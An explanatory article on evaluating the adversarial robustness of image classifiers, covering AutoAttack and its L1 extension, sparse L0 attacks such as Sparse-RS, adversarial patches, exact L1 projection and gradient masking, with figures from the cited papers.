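# Extending standard attack ensembles to sparse perturbations, adversarial patches and several norms at once

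## What do standard attack ensembles test, and which threats do they leave out?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A change too faint for a person to notice can often turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change, and an attack ensemble is a fixed set of attacks that researchers run against the same model to measure how well it resists. The standard ensemble is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It measures resistance to small changes spread over the whole image. An attacker could also completely repaint a few pixels or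 put a sticker in one corner, and a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a model would resist either.

Any measurement of robustness starts from a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Capabilities are usually defined by a distance and a budget ε, and the attacker may use any valid image z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. With the L-infinity distance, ε limits the largest change to any single colour value. With L2, it limits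 the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the worst attack the budget allows. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run attacks instead. An attack that fools the model within the budget proves that the image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would work. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) by Zhang and colleagues, a proof guarantees 93.32% and AutoAttack measures 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.38%. Gaps this small are rare for larger networks, and most published comparisons rely on the upper bound alone.

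### AutoAttack's four members

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use APGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets the step size automatically. PGD computes which small change to the input would most increase the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It takes a step in that direction, then projects the result onto the nearest point in the allowed set. In standard PGD, the user picks the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look strong. APGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point found. Each run lasts 100 iterations.

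The first of these two members maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a network's raw outputs (its logits) are very large, p rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so it no longer gives the attack a direction to follow. On a model by Atzmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, the cross-entropy version left accuracy at 79.67%, while the whole ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing that model's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, makes ordinary PGD far more effective.

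The other APGD member avoids the problem with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack runs a targeted variant that aims at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn.

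The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whatever the budget. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) approximate the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and project both the current point and the original image onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. Once that point is misclassified, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so that it stays near the boundary as it gets closer to the original. FAB needs no step size, and rescaling the logits does not affect it. AutoAttack again uses nine target classes.

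*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the only black-box attack in AutoAttack. It uses random search. At each step it changes a square at a random position, queries the model for its new scores, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Because the attack uses no gradients, a defence cannot stop it by masking them. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

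AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, since all four search within the same budget and one success proves the image vulnerable. Combining the attacks also matters in practice, because each of them fails on some model. Against a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left 40.0% accuracy, the DLR attack 32.3%, FAB 79.3% (no effect at all) and Square Attack 20.4%. Together they left 18.5%, so some images that survived Square Attack were broken by another attack. Across 49 models without random components, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. They recommended the ensemble as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

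### Sparse changes, patches and unions

The 2020 ensemble covers L-infinity and L2 perturbations. It leaves out several other threat models that matter here, all of which allow changes that a person could easily see but that keep the picture's content recognisable.

L0 counts how many elements differ from the original, and each can change by any amount within the valid colour range. An element can be a pixel or a single colour value. A colour pixel holds three values (red, green and blue), so a budget of 20 pixels covers up to 60 values. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats the two counts as separate threat models whose results are not directly comparable. For example, with a budget of 50, its attack raised the error rate of VGG, an ordinary network for the ImageNet photograph dataset, to 98.2% when counting pixels and 92.8% when counting single values.

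The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes it makes. Under an L1 limit, an attacker can make tiny changes across the whole image or larger changes to a few values, and in practice the effective attacks come close to changing only a few.

An adversarial patch is a small connected region whose content, and often position, the attacker chooses freely. In *Sparse-RS* the patches measure 20 × 20 pixels on images of 224 × 224, about 0.8% of the area. Such a patch is formally an L0 change of 400 pixels, but the search problem is very different. A 5 × 5 patch fits on a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, while 20 scattered pixels can be arranged in roughly 5 × 10⁴¹ ways. Most of the difficulty with patches is therefore probably in choosing their content, whereas with scattered pixels the attacker also has to find the right locations.

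A norm ball is the set of all changes within one budget. A union of norm balls contains every change within at least one of several budgets, for example L-infinity 8/255, L2 0.5 or L1 12. Union accuracy measures how many images are robust to the union, meaning that they survive the attacks in every ball.

AutoAttack has since added an L1 version, but not an L0 one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) had no AutoAttack baseline for L0 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, and they note that existing benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack under L-infinity and L2.

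### How the usual budgets compare

A generous budget in one norm does not cover the others, as the arithmetic for a CIFAR-10 image shows. The image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and so 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual budgets as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. L0 budgets vary more from paper to paper. The comparison here uses 20 pixels, close to the 24 that *Sparse-RS* allows on this dataset.

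If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 (about 0.031), the perturbation has an L1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 and an L2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. If the attacker instead flips 20 pixels from black to white, 60 values change by 1 each, so the L1 norm is 60 and the L2 norm is √60 ≈ 7.7. The same calculations give the other rows.

| Budget | Most pixels changed | Largest L1 | Largest L2 | Largest L-infinity |
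|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| L2 0.5 | 1,024 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 12 | 1,024 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| L0, 20 pixels | 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |

None of the four balls contains another, because in each column the rows for the other three norms all exceed that column's budget, mostly by a wide margin. Some of the maxima require pixels that start fully black or white, but the conclusion holds for every image, because any value between 0 and 1 can move by at least 0.5 in one direction. Changing twenty pixels can therefore always produce a perturbation of at least 30 in L1 and 3.9 in L2.

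An L1 budget of 12 allows an attack to flip four pixels from black to white, or to change every value in the image by about 1/255. An L2 budget of 0.5 is too small to change even one colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

### Why a suite can overstate robustness

A robustness score can be too high because nobody tested the threat that matters, because the attack searched the set of allowed perturbations poorly, or because the defence obstructed the attack. These problems need different remedies, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about attacks and defences.

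A published robust accuracy may be accurate for the threat it was measured against but not hold for others. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model is useful to know about but does not break the defence. Accuracy can still drop sharply under such an attack. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model that Gowal and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks. The model kept 66.5% robust accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 but only 9.1% at an L1 radius of 12. A model that Zhong and colleagues had trained against L0 attacks ranked first of 20 under L0, but its robust accuracy was 0.0% under L-infinity, 0.2% under L1 and 7.4% under L2.

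The Gowal model also kept 64.2% accuracy at L2 0.5, even though the L2 ball is not inside the L-infinity ball. So the table of budgets shows where robustness may fail to carry over, but finding out whether it does requires testing.

An evaluator can choose the right threat model and still use an attack that searches it badly. PGD works well for L-infinity and L2, where the allowed set is a solid region that is easy to project onto. The L0 set instead consists of an enormous number of separate choices of pixels. A method that moves in small continuous steps tends to get stuck on a mediocre choice. On the VGG network with 50 pixels, Croce and colleagues measured 87.0% error with a white-box L0 version of PGD, compared with 98.2% for their black-box random search. VGG had ordinary training and no defence, so the difference has to come from the search.

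L1 has a milder form of the same problem. The valid images within an L1 budget form the intersection of the L1 ball with the box of legal colour values. Older attacks used a shortcut to project onto this intersection, and Croce and Hein proved in *Mind the Box* that the shortcut leaves part of it out of reach.

Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes: a step in the defence may have no usable derivative, random components may make each gradient unreliable, or a very long computation may make the gradient vanish or explode. The paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and defeated six of those completely and one partially. The Xiao model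 also shows the effect under L1. With a budget of 12, three different gradient attacks left its accuracy between 72.6% and 78.9%, compared with 79.4% on unaltered images, while an L1 adaptation of Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking, such as random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients, although many papers had come to treat the checks as sufficient.

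Under sparse threats, a black-box attack can beat a gradient attack even when the model doesn't mask its gradients. Random search beat PGD on the undefended VGG network because PGD chooses pixels poorly. An evaluator who saw the same gap on a defended model could easily attribute it to gradient masking by the defence. As a control, Carlini and colleagues recommend running the same attack on a similar model without the defence. If the gradient attack falls behind there too, its search method is at least part of the problem.

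## Why did the L1 norm need its own version of AutoAttack?

Under an L-infinity limit, an attack can stay within both the budget and the valid colour range by clipping each value separately. An L1 budget is a single total shared by all the values, so when the colour range limits the change to one value, a good attack should use the leftover budget on other values. The gradient attacks used for L1 before 2021 often failed to do this. They also changed a fixed number of values at each step, although the best number varies from image to image. Croce and Hein fixed both problems in L1-APGD and built L1-AutoAttack around it. When they tested published models with the new ensemble, some L1 robustness figures fell by a few points and others collapsed.

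### Earlier L1 attacks

*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the elastic-net attack (EAD), one of the first widely used L1 attacks. It minimises the sum of a term that shrinks as the model gets closer to a wrong answer, the squared L2 norm of the change, and β times the change's L1 norm. With β = 0, EAD is the same as the leading L2 attack of the time. A positive β pushes small changes to exactly zero, which makes the result sparser. EAD has no fixed budget, so it has to find the right weight for the first term by trial, which by default takes nine full runs of the attack.

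Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used EAD to attack an MNIST model that the Madry Lab had trained against L-infinity changes and opened to a public attack competition. The competition let each pixel change by at most 0.3. Without that limit, EAD generated transferable adversarial examples, which fool models other than the ones they were built on.

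EAD is too slow for adversarial training, which constantly needs new attacks on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore looked for an L1 version of PGD. PGD's steepest step changes every value in the image under L-infinity, but under L1 it changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

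Their attack, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), changes more values at once. At each step, it selects the values whose gradients lie above a chosen percentile and changes them all by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss. At the 99th percentile, it changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10. SLIDE also skips any value already at 0 or 1 if the step would take it out of that range. With a budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), SLIDE and EAD both left 66.6% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks. On an L-infinity-trained model, SLIDE left 19.4% and EAD 17.6%. SLIDE was nearly as strong as EAD and needed much less computation.

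SLIDE did far worse on an MNIST model that Tramèr and Boneh had trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. With an L1 budget of 10, SLIDE left 66.9% accuracy, while the Pointwise Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, left 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the gap to the network's first layer, where some filters output zero until a pixel rises above 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient through these filters is zero and can't guide an attack to the right pixels. This gradient masking doesn't weaken an L-infinity attack limited to 0.3, which can't push a black pixel past the threshold anyway. An L1 attack can push pixels past it, so the same masking can hamper a gradient-based L1 attack and make the model look much more robust than it is.

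### The exact projection

An L1 attacker can use only the part of the L1 ball that lies inside the box of legal colour values. For L-infinity, the corresponding set is just a smaller box. For L2, the usual budget of 0.5 is small enough that the colour range matters less. But the usual L1 budget is 12, so the ball extends far outside the box in many directions.

SLIDE and a similar attack by Maini and colleagues projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the result to the box. This always gives a valid perturbation, but often not the one closest to the point the gradient step reached.

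Suppose an image has three values, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), and an attack proposes a change of (0.8, 0.3, 0) with a budget of 0.5. The change adds up to 1.1, which is over the budget. Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the total fits. Here λ is 0.3, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0). But the first value can only rise by 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0, 0). Projecting and then clipping has removed a useful change to the second value to make room for a change to the first that the colour range doesn't allow.

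The exact projection considers both limits together. The first value can change by 0.1 and the second by the full 0.3, and these add up to 0.4, which is already within the budget. Nothing more has to go, and the result is (0.1, 0.3, 0). The shortcut uses 0.1 of the budget and the exact projection uses 0.4. (The last 0.1 stays unspent because a projection returns the allowed point nearest to the proposal, not the largest allowed change.)

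If the proposed change to the second value were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the exact projection would also need to subtract λ = 0.2. It would give (0.1, 0.4, 0), which uses the whole budget, while the shortcut would give (0.1, 0.15, 0), which uses half.

In general, for an image x with d colour values, let u be the proposed image, and let γᵢ be the room that value i has before it hits 0 or 1 in the direction of its change. For a given λ, the perturbation uses a total of

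Σᵢ max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

If this total is within the budget at λ = 0, the projection only has to clip. Otherwise it needs the λ at which the total equals the budget. As λ grows, the total falls piecewise linearly, and its slope can change only at the points |uᵢ − xᵢ| and |uᵢ − xᵢ| − γᵢ. An algorithm can sort these 2d points and go through them once to find λ. Sorting takes most of the time, so the projection runs in O(d log d). The ordinary L1 projection takes time of the same order, so the shortcut doesn't even save much time.

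Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut's result is never further from the original image in L1 distance than the exact projection's, and that it is strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. They also simulated attack steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE's steps do with 31, the shortcut tended to land deep inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. Replacing the shortcut with the exact projection made SLIDE only slightly stronger on the two models they plotted, so the shortcut can't be the only reason SLIDE is weak.

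### How many values should a step change?

The colour range also changes which step is steepest. The value with the largest gradient can change only until it reaches the limit of its range. The rest of the budget then goes to the value with the next-largest gradient, and so on until it is used up. If the image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room to move 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 of them. Croce and Hein's exact calculation gives an expected 24.7. This partly justifies moving many values at once in SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh chose to do for efficiency. But the number depends on the image and the gradient. If the values with the largest gradients are black and need to become white, the budget covers only 12 of them, but if they are already close to their limits, it covers many more.

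A fixed number therefore suits some models and not others. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 models with five settings, changing from 0.1% to 10% of the values per step. The default of 1% worked best for eight models, 3% for three and 0.1% for one. On a model by Carmon and colleagues, accuracy under SLIDE was 19.7% at the default setting and 64.4% at 10%, so an evaluator who had tried only 10% would have reported that the model was fairly robust.

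L1-APGD takes the same kind of step as SLIDE but adjusts during the search how many values each step changes. It starts with 20% of the values (614 on a CIFAR-10 image) to explore quickly. After every 4% of the iterations, it resets this number to the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far, divided by 1.5. The steps gradually become sparser, and near the end they change around 24 values on average, about what the theory predicts for a budget of 12.

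The step size starts at the full budget ε. At each check, L1-APGD measures how much the number of values changed per step has fallen. If it has fallen by 5% or less, the search has probably settled near a solution that long steps would overshoot, so the algorithm divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If it has fallen by more, the step size returns to ε and the search restarts from the best point found. Sparser steps can reach parts of the allowed set that denser ones could not, and it makes sense to explore those parts with long steps first.

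The full version also begins the search outside the budget. The most damaging perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, where most values are unchanged, and a search confined to that set can take many iterations to reach them. These points are easier to approach when the search uses a larger set, because they lie in its interior. L1-APGD therefore uses a budget of 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the last 40%, which is the only phase that produces valid adversarial examples. Between phases, it projects the current result exactly onto the next, smaller set.

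With 100 iterations, L1-APGD left lower accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was the model by Xiao and colleagues, which masks its gradients. On a model by Augustin and colleagues, for example, L1-APGD left 37.1% accuracy and SLIDE left 48.8%. Croce and Hein plotted different run lengths for two models, and on both, even the version of L1-APGD without the larger budgets left lower accuracy after 25 iterations than SLIDE did after 100.

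### The other members of L1-AutoAttack

L1-AutoAttack keeps the structure of the original ensemble. It runs L1-APGD five times with the cross-entropy loss and five times with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations each. FAB already had an L1 version, so the ensemble uses it unchanged, again with nine target classes.

Square Attack needed more work. Croce and Hein started from its L2 version but measured all sizes in L1. The original algorithm places each candidate on the surface of the ball and then clips it to the colour range. This worked poorly under L1, probably for the same reason as SLIDE's shortcut. The new version multiplies the candidate perturbation by three and then applies the exact projection. This makes the candidates sparser, because many of the smaller changes are set to zero, and it makes the attack stronger. The limit is still 5,000 queries.

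L1-APGD alone is nearly as strong as the full ensemble on most models. For 11 of the 12, adding FAB and Square Attack lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. For the Xiao model, adding them lowered it from 27.2% to 16.9%. Square Attack is useful for rare models like this one or the MNIST network with its thresholds.

### How far did the reported figures fall?

Five of the 12 models had published L1 figures for a budget of 12. Madaan and colleagues trained one of these, and Maini and colleagues trained two (labelled AVG and MSD after their training methods), to resist L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks at once. The other two, one by Xu and Yang and one by Kim and colleagues, were trained against L-infinity attacks. Croce and Hein could not obtain Kim's original model, so they retrained it with the published code. They tested each model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, first with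 five earlier attacks (EAD, SLIDE, the Pointwise Attack and two others) and then with L1-AutoAttack. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Model | Unaltered images | Reported under L1 attack | Five earlier attacks combined | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan | 82.0 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Maini (AVG) | 84.6 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Maini (MSD) | 82.1 | 53.0 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
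| Xu and Yang | 83.8 | 59.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Kim (retrained) | 81.9 | 81.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

The last two rows show drops of 52 and 66 points, but the five earlier attacks, run together with plenty of iterations, produced almost exactly the same results. EAD alone, then three years old, reduced the Xu and Yang model's accuracy to 18.1%. The originally reported figures were therefore too high mainly because the evaluations were weak, even though stronger attacks were available. The figure reported for Kim's model is almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that the attack used to obtain it hardly worked.

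L1-AutoAttack gives a reliable answer without tuning and with less than half the computation of the five earlier attacks combined. Across all 12 models, it did better than that combination on seven, tied on one and was at most 0.7 points (seven of the 1,000 test images) worse on the other four. Used alone, each earlier attack overestimated at least one model's accuracy by more than ten points compared with L1-AutoAttack. On the four models tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it either beat the earlier attacks combined or came within 0.2 points of them.

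### Models that resist only the sparsest L1 attacks

Changing a fixed number of values per step also causes problems in adversarial training. Croce and Hein trained a model against SLIDE with ten steps and the default 1% setting. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell close to zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the model has learned to resist little besides the attack used in training. Croce and Hein hypothesized that SLIDE produces perturbations of similar sparsity every time, so training never covered the rest of the allowed set. When they trained with ten steps of L1-APGD instead, accuracy did not collapse. The resulting model had 60.3% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack, the highest of the 12 models. The earlier attacks reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, so it may be slightly overfitted to L1-APGD.

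Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, also found that attacks that change only the values with the largest gradients are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations. Models trained against these attacks can become vulnerable to denser perturbations with the same L1 norm. Their method steps along the whole gradient, then projects onto an L1 ball twice as large as the real budget, and needs only one attack step per training image. On CIFAR-10, the trained model had 50.3% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack, compared with 36.3% for a standard one-step method. Training with several steps of APGD gave 55.8% but took almost four times as long.

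These failures are evidence that non-sparse perturbations in the L1 ball are a real threat. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) cites Jiang and colleagues for this point, noting that L1-AutoAttack finds non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses, so an L1 limit does not guarantee sparsity.

### Can L1 stand in for sparsity?

There is a good mathematical reason to use L1 as a substitute for L0. The smallest convex set that contains every change to at most k values, each by at most 1, is the set of changes with an L1 norm of at most k and no value changed by more than 1. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Gradient methods work much better on a convex set than on a large collection of separate pixel choices. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) also found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that the loss is less smooth in L0 adversarial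 training than in L1 training. But the convex set includes every average of sparse changes, and the average of many different sparse changes can alter a large part of the image slightly.

In *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the L1 budget fixed, at 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, and capped how much any single value could change, from 64/255 down to 2/255. They enforced the cap with the same kind of exact projection as L1-APGD, but with a narrower box. They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN on six models with ordinary training, which gives 18 settings. For each setting, they picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack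 turned into errors.

In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success, partly because the selection rule guarantees at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative. In 11 settings the selected cap was 8/255 or lower, so the perturbations also fit within the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. On an ImageNet model, L1-APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. An attack must change at least 1,275 values to use a budget of 20 under that cap.

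The capped attack spreads its changes more widely than uncapped L1-APGD, even when both make the same total change. To test whether the capped attack had just used less of the budget, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with the total that the capped attack had used. On CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.31 for the uncapped attack and 0.06 for the capped one. The sparse solutions that L1-APGD normally returns are therefore only one of several ways to fool these models.

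An attack has to enforce the cap during its search. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, Shirian and colleagues found that L1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% when it enforced the cap at every step, but on 46.7% when they clipped the result only at the end. For FMN the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN probably drops further because it looks for the smallest change that works, so even a little clipping can make it fail. SLIDE's shortcut had a milder form of the same problem, because clipping at the end discards budget that the search could have moved to other values.

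Some capped attacks did better than uncapped ones. On an ImageNet vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. These were single runs of 100 iterations, whereas L1-AutoAttack uses ten runs. On a different ImageNet model, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from 4 points to 2. An evaluator with spare computing time could still add a capped run to an L1 test, because any adversarial example it finds is valid in that test.

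The evidence is weaker for adversarially trained models. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained model, L1-APGD kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255, but it had succeeded on only 8.7% of images without the cap. On two L-infinity-trained transformers, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This would make sense if those models resist small changes and are fooled mainly by large ones. However, SLIDE lost nothing on one of the two transformers with a cap of 4/255, so the result depends on the attack as well as the model.

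A successful L1 attack on an ordinary model is poor evidence that the model is specifically weak to sparse changes, since a diffuse perturbation with the same L1 norm often works as well. Good L1 robustness also does not establish L0 robustness, because an L1 budget of 12 is too small to repaint 20 pixels completely.

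## How does random search find sparse perturbations that gradient attacks miss?

A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 50,176 pixels, so an L0 attack that changes 50 of them can choose them in roughly 10¹⁷⁰ ways, even more than on CIFAR-10. The gradient estimates how useful it would be to change each pixel, but the estimate is only reliable for small colour changes, and an L0 attack can repaint a pixel completely. Sparse-RS ignores the gradient and uses random search, as Square Attack does.

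### Why projected gradient steps get stuck

Croce and Hein adapted PGD to L0 in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their version, PGD0, takes an ordinary gradient step, which changes pixels all over the image, and then projects the result by keeping k pixels and restoring the rest. To choose the k pixels, it clips each proposed colour to the legal range and computes a gain:

φᵢ = ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖²

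Here xᵢ is the pixel's original colour, yᵢ the proposed colour and zᵢ the clipped one. The k pixels with the largest gains keep their clipped colours. This projection is exact, so PGD0 doesn't have the flaw that weakened SLIDE under L1, but it can still get stuck.

Suppose PGD0 can change one pixel of a black greyscale image and has turned pixel A white, although pixel B would have been a better choice. A gradient step now raises B from 0 to 0.3 and leaves A unchanged. The projection keeps the pixel with the larger gain, which is 1 for A and 0.09 for B, so it turns B black again. The next step starts from the same image and is undone in the same way. B can replace A only if a single step raises it by more than 1, which is the whole colour range.

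PGD0 therefore needs very large steps. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used a step size that moves each colour value by 0.5 on average. But the attack then chooses pixels using gradients that are reliable only for much smaller changes.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how bad these predictions are by pausing a sparse attack partway through, trying each unused pixel in turn, and comparing the true effect with the gradient's prediction. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two of the ImageNet models, adding a pixel from the gradient's top 0.1% made the attack slightly worse on average.

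### CornerSearch and its cost

In the same paper, Croce and Hein also introduced CornerSearch, a black-box attack. It changes one pixel at a time to each of the eight corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. It ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they move the output towards a wrong class. It then tests random combinations of the top N changes, picking the change at rank i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, the top change is 199 times as likely to be picked as the last. The combinations start with two pixels and grow until one succeeds or the attack reaches its limit.

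On a small CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool, a white-box attack that uses L1 as a substitute for L0. But CornerSearch first ranks pixels by the effect of changing each one in the original image, which takes eight queries per pixel, or 401,408 for an ImageNet picture. It then samples each combination of pixels independently, so it can't improve a combination that almost worked.

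### How the L0 version of Sparse-RS works

Sparse-RS also uses the corners of the colour cube, but it improves a single selection of pixels step by step:

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each to a random corner of the colour cube.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and replace them with the same number of new ones, again at random corners. The other selected pixels keep their colours.
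3. Query the model and compute the margin loss, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the loss is negative, which means that the model is wrong, or until the queries run out.

The number of pixels in each swap shrinks during the search. With the ImageNet settings for 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, the search swaps about eight pixels at a time for the first 50 queries, then four, and only one from query 4,000 onwards. Like APGD's shrinking step size, this schedule lets the search explore at first and refine the perturbation later. When Croce and colleagues held the number constant, large swaps lowered the success rate and small ones made the search slower.

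In the example with pixels A and B, Sparse-RS can restore A and turn B fully white in one swap. The model's output then shows directly whether B is the better pixel to change. Every candidate has exactly k selected pixels, so the attack needs no projection. Using only the corners of the RGB cube rules out intermediate colours, one of which might work better, but it leaves only eight colours to try per pixel and makes each change as large as possible.

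### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Croce and colleagues attacked two normally trained ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 500 validation images, changing at most 50 pixels per image. Sparse-RS was limited to 10,000 queries, while PGD0 had full access to gradients and ran for 2,000 iterations. On CIFAR-10, they attacked two robust ResNet-18 networks, one trained against L2 attacks and the other against L1 attacks, changing at most 24 pixels per image. The table shows robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

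| Attack | Access | VGG, 50 pixels | ResNet-50, 50 pixels | L2-trained, 24 pixels | L1-trained, 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | Gradients | 87.0 | 81.2 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| CornerSearch | Scores | 82.0 | 72.0 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 98.2 | 95.8 | 85.7 | 81.0 |

CornerSearch used about 600,000 queries per image on ImageNet, so Croce and colleagues ran it on only 100 images there. Sparse-RS usually needed far fewer queries than its limit, with a median of 88 on VGG and 150 on ResNet-50. A few hard images raised the means to 737 and 1,176.

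Sparse-RS had a much smaller lead over gradient attacks when the budget counted single colour values instead of pixels. With 50 values, it reached 92.8% and 88.8% robust error on the two ImageNet networks, compared with 89.6% and 87.2% for a white-box attack called PDPGD. In targeted attacks with 150 values, PDPGD did better, succeeding on 94.2% of images on ResNet-50 compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS. PDPGD also has a pixel version, but the software library that Croce and colleagues used did not include it. The pixel results therefore show that Sparse-RS beats PGD0, but they don't include a comparison with PDPGD, which may have been the strongest gradient attack of the time.

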